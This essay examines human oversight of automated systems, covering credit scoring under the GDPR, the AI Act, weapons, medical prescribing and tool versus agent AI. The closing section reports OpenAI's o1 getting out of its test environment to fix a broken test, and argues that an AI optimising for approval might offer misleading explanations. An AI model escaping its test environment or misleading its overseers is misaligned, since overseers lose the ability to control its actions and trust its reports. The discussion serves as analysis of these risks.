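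A harder case arises when one company computes a score and another acts on it. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, dealt with this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

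If the court had accepted that SCHUFA decided nothing, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA would not have owed her one, and the lender could not have explained a score it had not computed. The open question was whether a score is a decision at all. As Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out, nobody disputed that a computer produced the score or that refusing credit is serious enough for Article 22.

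The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The judges relied on a German court's finding that banks refused applicants with inadequate scores in almost all cases. They also held that Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits such decisions in principle, so a company can break the rule even if nobody complains. They left the German court to decide whether a German law on credit scoring provided a valid exception.

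This test is better than asking whether a clerk was present, because it depends on how lenders use the score. But the share of low scores that end in refusal is a kind of override rate, and it can mislead in the same way. A bank could improve its figure without anyone exercising judgement, for example by having clerks approve one in ten low-scoring applicants at random.

The judgment did more to help OQ get an explanation. In 2025 the same court went further in a case about a mobile phone company that had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. The court ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data.

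Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of the Digital Omnibus package. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' chambers in Brussels, objected that the rewrite would replace a general ban and make automated decisions easier. The proposal would also have clarified that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. The member states' draft of May 2026 moved this clarification to a recital, which helps explain a law but is not binding, and kept the wording about a right not to be subject to such decisions. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, regrets the move to a recital because he considers the clarification the most useful part of the Commission's proposal for Article 22.

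The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. None of it is law yet, because the European Parliament must adopt its own position before the two can negotiate (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). For now, the existing text of Article 22 applies, as the court interpreted it in 2023.

### Oversight by design

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals more directly with the quality of review. Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include many systems for hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 14 also mentions automation bias by name and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it.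 Another article requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Teaching people about automation bias is probably the weakest of these safeguards. In Skitka's study, it made students follow bad advice less often but did not help them notice what the computer had missed.

When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Suppose each of them would wrongly confirm 30 per cent of false matches. If they judge independently, both will confirm only 9 per cent. If the second sees the first's answer and always agrees, the figure stays at 30 per cent. The safeguard therefore depends on whether employers keep the two checks separate, even when the queue is long.

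Nobody can say yet how well Article 14 works, because it does not yet apply. High-risk systems were originally due to start complying in August 2026, but EU amendments with fixed delays entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The amendments mainly changed deadlines and supervision and left the Act's basic approach alone, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

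### Green's case against oversight rules

Some critics think these rules do harm even when organisations obey them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on how governments use algorithms. Some banned decisions made solely by a machine, some protected officials' freedom to depart from its advice, and some required "meaningful" human input. Green argued that all of these policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which research shows people do badly.

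He then argued that the promise of oversight leads people to accept bad systems. An agency that could not justify using an algorithm on its own can say that an official will correct the algorithm's mistakes. People debate the official's role instead of asking whether the agency should use the algorithm at all. If the algorithm does harm, its vendor and the agency's leaders can blame the official.

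In a 2016 Wisconsin case that fits this account well, Eric Loomis objected that a judge had used COMPAS to help sentence him. COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and its workings were a trade secret. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider such scores if the scores did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings about their limits. The court relied on the judge's discretion to make a secretly calculated score acceptable, without evidence that the warnings would change how judges used it.

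A worse case comes from the Netherlands, where the tax authority used software to estimate the risk that a claim for childcare benefit was wrong. An official then reviewed the claims with the highest risk scores, and the software formally made no decisions. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials did not learn why the software had rated a claim as risky. *When is a decision automated*, a legal study, reports that many families whom the authority accused of fraud fell into debt and poverty, and that the state took more than a thousand children into care.

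These cases support Green's first claim better than his second, that oversight rules legitimise bad systems. To show that, we would need to know which systems governments would have rejected without the rules, and there is little evidence about this. The Dutch law was also very harsh. The authority demanded a full year's benefit back over small errors, so a careful official might have found the same errors and demanded the same money.

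Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision and to provide evidence that people can oversee it in the proposed way, with public review before the agency adopts it. He does not propose removing the officials and leaving the algorithms in place. The evidence could come from cases with planted errors, like the ones a bank might slip into a clerk's queue. However, people may make worse decisions without the algorithm. The mortgage software of the 1990s predicted defaults better than underwriters did, so keeping it out until someone had proved the oversight worked could have led lenders to deny loans to people who would have repaid them.

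### Who takes the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how the overseer, as the nearest human operator, can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

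One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room seemed to show that it had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Misled about the state of the reactor, the operators reduced the emergency cooling, and much of the early blame fell on them. They had the authority to act but lacked the information they needed, like the patient in Wiener's comparison who gets no signals from his limbs.

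Often the operator has done something wrong. In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. The board blamed Vasquez's inattention but also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive. Google had discovered years earlier that its own employees became inattentive in its self-driving cars. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

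Liability can still be useful if Elish is right, but its effect depends on who bears it. A company that must bear the full loss from each error, as in the payment-system example, has good reason to keep an attentive reviewer. If the company can pass the blame to the reviewer, it has no more reason than before to slow the queue, hire a second reviewer or improve the screen. A reviewer who risks punishment may read more carefully for a while, but cannot make those changes.

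The right to contest a decision can be valuable when routine review catches few errors. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. A clerk who reads all 1,000 files and catches 14 per cent of the errors will correct 7. Now suppose the clerk reads a file only if the applicant objects, and that 40 per cent of the wrongly refused applicants object, along with 5 per cent of the others. The clerk then reads about 68 files, 20 of which contain an error. Because the applicants have pointed out what they think is wrong, the clerk might now catch 70 per cent of these errors. The clerk would then correct 14 errors instead of 7, while reading about a fifteenth as many files.

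Applicants often have information the software lacks, for example that a debt on their record belongs to someone with the same name. With this kind of information, a person can still improve an accurate model's decisions. But applicants can point out the mistake only if they learn what the lender relied on, which is why OQ's request for an explanation mattered.

Letting people object to decisions does not remove the need for a good system. In the example, 30 of the 50 wrongly refused applicants never complain, and nobody objects to a mistake in their own favour. Many of the Dutch parents used their right of appeal, but until 2019 the country's highest administrative court upheld the authority's harsh reading of the law.

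### Weapons

An appeal can't help someone a missile has already hit, so any human judgement about a weapon has to come before it strikes, and sometimes there is very little time to make it.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed all three people aboard. Britain's Ministry of Defence investigated the loss of the Tornado and found that the Patriot's computer had classified it as a radar-homing missile because of the way it was flying, and had received no signal identifying it as friendly. The crew, who were "in the loop" in the usual sense, had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

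In the second case, nobody specifically decided to fire, according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a history of autonomous weapons by a former Pentagon official. A Patriot system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. A rule that a person must approve every launch might have saved the Navy pilot, but it would not have saved the Tornado's crew, because people did approve that launch.

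In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Army had trained Patriot crews to trust the software. The system's largely automatic procedures were designed for a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties while the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 5,000 for a missile, it would have raised about eight false alarms along with the nine real ones, and nearly half of the targets it presented would have been friendly aircraft. Crews therefore needed to be much more suspicious of the system in Iraq than they would in a heavy missile attack. The board recommended giving operators more control.

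The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves, once before development and again before use. But the directive exempts from this review some human-supervised systems that defend a place against sudden or massed attacks, which is roughly what the Patriot missile defense system does.

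The flexible wording is defensible, because requiring a person to approve each shot may get a base destroyed when twenty missiles are coming at it. Commanders can still use their judgement earlier, when they decide where to put the battery, which targets it may attack and whether to switch on its automatic mode. In Iraq in 2003, good judgement might have meant leaving that mode off while nearly everything in the sky was friendly. But a commander can't tell from the word "appropriate" when the level of human judgement is too low. The directive would be easier to enforce if it tied the permitted mode to something measurable, such as the ratio of friendly to hostile aircraft.

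On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to draft international rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that 128 states took part and that drafting is to take two years. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. The countries with the most advanced weapons are therefore among the least willing to accept a binding limit. Even a binding rule would have to require more than human approval, since the Tornado's crew died although a human had given approval.

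### Utah's timetable

Utah has tried a different kind of rule, which requires a human decision at first and then phases it out. On 5 October 2026 the state began a pilot in which software from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The software can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews prescriptions after the software has issued them, and after that checks a weekly sample.

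On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the software goes from level 5 to about level 7 after the hundredth patient, when it starts to issue prescriptions that no doctor has seen. Requiring approval only at first has some advantages over requiring it forever. The doctor checks the software's work while it is new, and 100 patients may be few enough to keep the doctor's attention fresh. The state also announced the transfer of authority in advance, whereas in many workplaces it happens because reviewers gradually stop reading.

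But a number of patients is not evidence of safety by itself. Let p be the share of prescriptions that contain an error and d the share of those errors that the doctor catches. The chance that the doctor finds nothing wrong in n prescriptions is (1 − p·d)ⁿ. If that happens, the highest error rate that one cannot rule out with 95 per cent confidence is roughly

p = 3 / (n·d).

| Prescriptions reviewed without finding an error | Doctor catches every error | Doctor catches 60% | Doctor catches 14% |
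|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 5% | 21% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1% | 4% |

The last column uses the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. Doctors may well do better with prescriptions, but a perfect record can't show this, because a doctor who approved everything without reading it would have one too.

Before the first step, Utah needs an estimate of how many errors the doctor catches. The company could add invented patients to the queue, such as one who mentions a pregnancy and for whom the software appears to recommend a cream that is unsafe in pregnancy. A second doctor could also choose treatments for some real patients without seeing the software's choice. The state could then set a maximum error rate in advance, perhaps the rate for doctors who treat acne online, and keep requiring the doctor's approval until the software meets it.

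By the 500th patient, the state should also know what happened to the earlier ones, including bad reactions and cases where the rash turned out not to be acne. The record may still miss rare problems. If the software makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, there is only about a 39 per cent chance that any of the first 500 will be affected. Utah can accept more uncertainty with acne creams than it should with stronger drugs, because most mistakes with the creams cause irritation rather than lasting harm.

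Weekly samples are mainly useful for noticing that something has changed. Suppose the doctor checks 20 prescriptions a week and catches every error in them. If the error rate rises from 1 to 5 per cent, the chance of finding at least one error in a week rises from 18 to 64 per cent, so it may take several weeks to tell a real deterioration from bad luck. The state should decide beforehand how many errors in how many weeks would bring back approval of every prescription. Claude Code follows a simple version of such a rule when it returns to manual approval after repeated blocks. A major change to the software should also restart the count, because the first 500 prescriptions are weak evidence about a model that did not write them.

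## Where has augmentation lasted?

Utah requires a doctor's approval only until its prescribing software has built up a track record. In some other occupations, people have worked with computers for decades and still make the main decisions. The best-known examples are accountants, designers, radiologists and airline pilots, although computers have taken over part of the work in all four.

### Spreadsheets

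VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, went on sale in 1979. Before then, anyone who changed one figure in a budget had to recalculate by hand every figure that depended on it. According to WFAE (2015), an American public radio station, the program did in seconds what used to take a person a day. Many bookkeepers and clerks lost their jobs to it, but accountants gained work because clients started asking "what if" questions that had been too expensive to answer.

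The United States has 400,000 fewer accounting clerks than in 1980 and 600,000 more accountants, according to a count by the podcast Planet Money reported in the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*. Morgan Stanley's figures, in Business Insider's *Worried AI will take your job*, show that the number of bookkeepers and clerks fell from about 2 million to just above 1.5 million between 1987 and 2000, while the number of accountants and auditors rose from 1.3 to 1.5 million. That rise of about 15 per cent was smaller than the growth in total American employment, which was about a fifth. The number of management analysts and financial managers grew much more, from 0.6 to 1.5 million. Spreadsheets probably contributed to this growth, but these totals can't show how much, or whether any of the displaced clerks got the new jobs.

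A spreadsheet calculates whatever its user tells it to. The user still has to decide which costs matter and how sales will respond to a higher price, and the answers differ for every business. Anyone who doubts a result can click on a cell and read the formula, though people often don't. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published an influential paper on government debt in which one average left out five countries because a formula stopped a few rows too early. A graduate student found the mistake in 2013, after they sent him the spreadsheet.

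### Design software

Ivan Sutherland finished Sketchpad, an early drawing program, at MIT in 1963. The user drew roughly on a screen with a light pen and told the program, for example, that two lines should be parallel, and the program corrected the drawing. AutoCAD brought computer-aided design to personal computers in 1982. When an architect moved a wall on paper, drafters had to redraw every sheet that showed it. Design software took over most of the redrawing, while architects still decided where to put the wall, much as Engelbart had imagined.

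Some programs now propose designs themselves. In 2018 engineers at General Motors gave Autodesk's software the requirements for a seat bracket. The software worked out more than 150 shapes, and the engineers chose among them. One was 40 per cent lighter and 20 per cent stronger than the existing bracket, and replaced eight parts with one.

Chip designers have handed much more of their work to software. In the early 1970s they drew circuits by hand. Today they describe in a specialised language what a circuit should do, and software chooses the logic gates, places them and routes the wires. The industry calls these tools "electronic design automation". Software can also check whether a layout is good, because a good layout computes the right outputs, runs fast enough and uses little power. There is no such test for whether a house suits a family, a street and a planning committee.

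### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though Inside Story quotes him as adding, "It might be ten years", a period that ended in 2026.

American hospitals are still short of radiologists. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Fortune (2026) reports that about 4,333 jobs were open in March 2026 and took an average of 130 days to fill. Average pay in 2025 was $520,000 according to Works in Progress, and $571,000 according to a survey cited by Fortune. The lower figure is 48 per cent above the 2015 average, or about 9 per cent after adjusting for the roughly 36 per cent rise in consumer prices. Official forecasters expect radiology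 employment to grow by 5 per cent from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

Hinton was much more accurate about the machines than about the jobs. Several companies' models beat radiologists on benchmark tests, and American regulators have cleared more than 700 radiology models. Most of these detect one condition in one type of image, and their accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points at a new hospital. These are weaknesses of the products on sale in 2025, and broader models may not have them.

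Better models alone will not remove the legal obstacles. A company that sells software to assist radiologists must show regulators that the software performs as well as existing products. Software that works without a doctor must also reliably reject images it can't read. Many malpractice insurers cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, is one of the few exceptions in use. Its maker agreed to pay for the software's errors if clinics follow the instructions.

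Demand for scans has also grown. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists' productivity rose within a year by 27 per cent for ordinary X-rays and 98 per cent for CT scans. Hospitals that made this change did not lay off radiologists, because doctors ordered more scans. Imaging per insured American patient rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008.

The more of a radiologist's job is reading images, the more demand would have to grow next time to keep everyone employed. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time reading images. If software did all of that, the remaining work would need 64 per cent of the staff, and the number of scans would have to rise by 56 per cent (1 ÷ 0.64) to keep them all. But a reader of the article objected that the study counted meals, teaching and surgical procedures that many radiologists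 don't do. If reading takes up 70 per cent of a typical radiologist's work, the number of scans would have to more than triple.

Radiologists still make the decisions, but their software has not always improved them. By 2010, an older kind of program helped to read about 74 per cent of American mammograms. In a large study, clinics that adopted such software did 20 per cent more biopsies but found no more cancer. In the Swedish screening trial, newer software replaced many second readings. Machines have therefore begun to take over some of the work, though the shortage of radiologists hides the effect on jobs.

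### Airline cockpits

An airliner in 1950 had two pilots, a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer in the cockpit. Better radios, navigation equipment and engine monitoring gradually made the last three unnecessary, according to CNN's *Why airplanes might soon have just one pilot*.

Pilots' unions slowed the move from three-person to two-person cockpits. United Airlines received its first Boeing 737 in 1968 but had to fly it with a crew of three until 1981, as Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner* recounts. In July of that year, the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement (1981) concluded that two people could safely operate the DC-9-80, a new jet designed for two. The American pilots' union, ALPA, accepted the conclusion. The number has stayed at two since, and US rules require at least two pilots on airliners, according to ALPA's *Two Pilots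 Always on the Flight Deck*.

Aircraft manufacturers now want to let one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, commissioned a study from the Dutch and German aerospace centres. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concludes that nobody can currently demonstrate that this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

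One of three main problems found with single-pilot flying is that the pilot may fall ill without anyone noticing. A colleague can see sweating or a change in skin colour and ask questions, but in one simulation still took about 90 seconds on average to notice. Sensors are less accurate than a colleague, and software that looks for illogical inputs is little use during the hours when the pilot doesn't need to make any.

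The sleeping pilot also needs time after waking before being able to help. Grogginess can last up to 35 minutes, enough time for an airliner flying at 900 kilometres an hour to cover 525 kilometres. In the simulator, the procedure barred the woken pilot from making decisions for 15 minutes, and most participants found it hard to follow when something had gone wrong.

Nobody checks what a lone pilot does. One participant chose an unsuitable airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the choice only after the second pilot came back. Software could check some predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues found nothing to replace all the checks that pilots make on each other.

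The study points more to a lack of proof than to danger. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems, and the simulator trials were small. One trial found no effect of grogginess on crew performance. EASA has postponed its own decision from 2027 to 2030, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025).

In September 2026 the FAA, the American aviation regulator, cancelled exemptions that had let specially trained pilots fly certain Cessna Citation business jets alone, so these jets again require a second pilot. The exemption policy had lasted 40 years and affected about 1,250 aircraft, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026). *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that flights with one pilot had twice the accident rate of flights with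 two. But the FAA also found improper training and falsified records, and refused or cancelled the exemptions of 13 of 14 training companies, so bad training may account for some of the accidents.

Unions still want a second pilot in the cockpit. The International Transport Workers' Federation joined the pilots' campaign in December 2026, and its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* calls the manufacturers' proposal cost-cutting. Unions have an interest in protecting jobs as well as passengers. The case for the proposal is not very strong either, since Rutten and colleagues expect no economic benefit unless regulators also relax the limits on pilots' working hours.

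### Mindell and the driverless taxi

In the 2015 book *Our Robots, Ourselves*, the MIT historian David Mindell argued from cases like the cockpit that full autonomy is not the natural end point of robotics. Hathaway's review, which has the same title, lists three "myths" that Mindell attacks: that machines progress from direct human control through remote control to full autonomy, that they replace people's jobs one for one, and that they can ever work entirely by themselves.

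In IEEE Spectrum's *Why fully autonomous robot cars hail from the 20th century*, Mindell said that human judgement tempered the machine's autonomy in all 30 to 40 of the book's examples. In one of them, the Apollo programme, planners first imagined fully automatic flights with astronauts as passengers, but the astronauts ended up handling many critical functions, according to CIO's *Cars should never be fully driverless, MIT prof says*. Mindell called full automation "a loser of an approach" in many other fields and expected cars to follow the same pattern.

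Driverless taxis are the hardest case for this view. By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). An independent study by an insurance industry institute, covering about 50 million miles, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The reduction ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026).

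Mindell could reply that people are still involved. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's service "is not autonomous driving", because staff help the cars remotely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 of these staff were on duty at any time, for 3,000 cars and 400,000 rides a week. That is about one person for every 43 cars, or less than two minutes of staff time per ride. The companies say their cars can reject the staff's advice, but Senator Markey's office, which investigated the companies, cites a federal inquiry that casts doubt on whether the cars always ignore dangerous advice.

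If two minutes of remote help is enough to make a taxi non-autonomous, Mindell's claim is hard to refute but uninformative, because every machine depends on somebody. It is more useful to ask who drives. The car now has both the task and the authority, as Google intended once it gave up on having a person supervise.

Motorways fit Mindell's argument better. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from them after three of its cars entered a construction closure and another tried to get round police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo stopped driverless motorway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept testing on motorways with specialists behind the wheel. Licklider had wanted people to handle unlikely situations like these. But Waymo may fix this fault, as it has others, and Mindell's examples tend to go out of date. In 2017, in Robohub's *On the future of human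 centered robotics*, he still cited chess as a game in which the strongest players were often human-machine teams, although by then people added little at tournament speed.

### Ten cases compared

The table shows whether people in each of ten cases lost the task, the authority to decide, or any real part in reviewing the result.

| Case | First division of labour | Latest division of labour | Kind of collapse | Apparent cause |
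|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | Clerks calculated, accountants analysed | Software calculates, people build and interpret the models | Task, in part | Each business asks different questions |
| Buildings and products | Designers decided, drafters drew | Software draws and tests, designers decide | Task, in part | Nobody can fully specify a good design |
| Chip layout | Engineers drew circuits | Engineers describe circuits, software lays them out | Task | Software can check the result |
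| Radiology | Radiologists read every image | Radiologists read most images, some with software's help | Task, in small part | Liability, regulation and rising demand |
| Airline cockpits | Five people shared the work | Two pilots supervise the automation and decide | Task, including three whole jobs | Rare disasters, regulators and unions |
| INTERNIST-1 and QMR | The program diagnosed | The doctor diagnosed, with QMR as a reference | None (the reverse happened) | The program knew too little about the patient |
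| American mortgages | Underwriters judged every file | Software approves ordinary loans | Task and authority | Measurable defaults, and loan buyers who rewarded its use |
| Chess with engines | People guided the engines and chose the moves | People still choose but add little | Task | Engines improved |
| Coding assistants | Programmers accepted each suggestion | Agents act, and programmers set goals | All three, for many users | The cost of attention |
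| Taxis | A driver drove, later with a digital map | The car drives, and remote staff advise | Task and authority | Measurable safety and the cost of drivers |

Machines took over some of the task in nine of the ten cases, but they gained authority in only three. The claim that augmentation repeatedly collapses into automation therefore fits most of these cases only if it is about tasks rather than authority.

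The proportions mean little beyond that, because famous cases are not a random sample. People write about radiologists because a well-known forecast failed, and about Waymo because an empty driver's seat is startling. People rarely write about an aid that its buyers stopped using after a year. A fairer method would be to take every decision aid on sale in, say, 1985 and find out what became of each.

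Some of the lasting cases may also just not have turned into automation yet. Suppose every augmenting system has a 3 per cent chance each year of becoming fully automated. All of them eventually would, but about 30 per cent would still not have done so after 40 years (0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30). Spreadsheets and two-pilot cockpits are a little older than that, while modern AI in radiology is only about ten years old. The yearly chance may also be rising, since an AI assistant can now build a whole spreadsheet from a short request, including the assumptions that accountants used to supply.

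### What kept people in place

People have kept their roles most securely in work where nobody could write down the goal. Software took over chip layout and decisions on ordinary mortgages once it had a clear target, such as a circuit's speed or a borrower's chance of default. But an architect's client often discovers what they want by rejecting drawings, so there is no finished specification to give a machine.

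People also keep their jobs where failures are rare and severe, because a replacement is hard to test. Suppose airliners with two pilots have one fatal accident in five million flights. To show with 95 per cent confidence that one pilot is no worse, an airline would need about 15 million flights without a fatal accident. At a thousand trial flights a day, that would take 41 years. Car crashes are common enough to compare directly. Over 50 million miles, human drivers would have had about 203 crashes of the kind counted in the insurance institute's study, and Waymo had about 64. Waymo could therefore use its driving record as evidence, while aircraft makers would have to rely mostly on simulations and engineering arguments.

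Liability keeps a person involved only until someone else accepts it. Hospitals need a radiologist's signature partly because their insurers demand one, but the maker of IDx-DR accepted liability itself. Mortgage buyers did something similar for lenders who followed the buyers' software.

Strong professions can delay a change for years. Pilots kept a third person in United's 737s for 13 years, but they lost that seat when a government task force found that a crew of two was safe, so the regulator's view of the evidence probably mattered more in the end than the pilots' strength as a profession. London's taxi drivers had a demanding licence, but it couldn't protect them from drivers who had maps and worked under different rules. Airline pilots have benefited from regulators, liability and the rarity of crashes together, so it is hard to tell how well any one of these would protect people alone.

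When output is easy to inspect, a person's review is more likely to be worth paying for. An architect can look at a plan for a minute and see that the front door opens onto the bins. But the person loses this advantage if a machine can inspect the output just as easily. Coding agents, for example, now run their own tests. People are least likely to be replaced where they can quickly recognise a bad result and nobody has managed to write a test that does the same.

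## Can advanced AI be kept as a tool by design?

Regulators kept two pilots in the cockpit, and clients who couldn't say what they wanted kept architects at work. Neither result depended much on the software's design. Some AI researchers hope to keep people in charge through design instead, by building "tool AI", which answers, analyses or advises but does not act on goals of its own.

### A map or a driver

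Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). The essay explained why he would not recommend donations to the institute, a small charity that worked on the dangers of very capable AI. He thought the institute had simply assumed that such an AI would be an agent, and he offered Google Maps as another model. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore.

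In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would best serve some goal, given the data. The tool then shows people the action and its likely consequences, whereas the agent carries it out. If programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out, they can leave out the second step. Karnofsky thought that almost all existing software could run as a tool, and that very capable AI probably could too.

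The products of the 2020s support him on the separation, since companies sell the same models both as chat services and as agents. But a customer can turn a tool into an agent by restoring the step the company left out. This takes only a short program that carries out the model's suggestions and reports the results back to it.

Karnofsky himself described how a tool might gain autonomy. If it needed more data, it would propose a way to collect them, and people would review the proposal. Once that process had proved reliable, programmers could let the AI skip some of the reviews. Utah is doing something similar with acne prescriptions. Removing reviews gradually is a sensible way to test a machine, but each step makes the system less of a tool.

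Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that a planner powerful enough to be useful would carry much of the danger of an agent. A driver can check a route by looking at it, but nobody can read a DNA sequence proposed by an AI and confirm its prediction that the resulting protein will cure a cancer. Programmers could tell the AI to prefer plans that people understand and approve of, but it would then search for whatever wins approval, and a misleading explanation might do that better than an honest one. Yudkowsky also doubted that software would naturally take the form of an adviser, since a car already adjusts its own fuel mixture without asking the driver.

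His argument is strongest where people cannot check the answer. It is much weaker for a mathematical proof that a simple program can verify, because it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or why. Tool AI could therefore be fairly safe for some very hard problems and unsafe for easier ones, such as advice on whom to hire, where a bad answer may look good for years.

### Gwern's two reasons

Karnofsky considered the objection that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that anyone that reckless would also ignore theories of AI safety, so security measures would be needed to stop them. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, later updated) treats choosing agents as normal rather than reckless, and gives two separate reasons for it.

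One reason is economic. In high-speed trading, for example, a firm that waits for a person to approve each trade will lose to rivals that do not. Customers usually want a result rather than advice. They use a map to get somewhere, and most would be happy to get there without driving. Gwern acknowledged that laws and the fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the change, but expected the economic pressure to remain.

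Programming, ordinary mortgages and taxis have since changed largely as this argument predicts. Radiology and airline cockpits have not, partly because of the obstacles Gwern mentioned. The economic reason therefore explains well what companies want, but predicts less well what they manage to do.

The other reason is that acting helps a system learn. Suppose an AI must find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material fails. If it can choose each test, it can start at 500 and keep halving the range, and ten tests narrow the range to about one degree (1,000 ÷ 2¹⁰ ≈ 1). If it only receives results from tests at random temperatures, it needs about 2,000 of them on average to do as well. Gwern's example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. It first learned to predict human moves, which made it about as good as a professional, and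 then became superhuman by playing against itself.

A tool could still get some of this benefit by naming the next temperature and letting a person run the test, which is practical for ten tests but not for millions of practice games. But AlphaGo played those games inside a computer, and many of the essay's other "actions" are also internal, such as choosing which part of an image to examine or how long to work on a problem. A system can do all of this and still leave every decision about the outside world to people. The argument from learning is good evidence that developers will train tools by methods meant for agents, but weaker evidence that the finished product must act.

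Large language models have partly confirmed the essay's claim. They learned most of their general knowledge by predicting existing text, without choosing what to read or trying anything out, so passive learning went further than the essay suggests. But companies then got large gains by letting models practise. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model called R1-Zero by rewarding it for correct answers to problems, mainly in mathematics and programming. Its score on an American mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

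Such training may also affect how a model behaves as a tool. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven. It cites OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. The model was pursuing its assigned task by a route nobody intended, which does not show that it had lasting goals of its own. But a developer who wants a passive adviser has reason to worry about training that rewards getting past obstacles.

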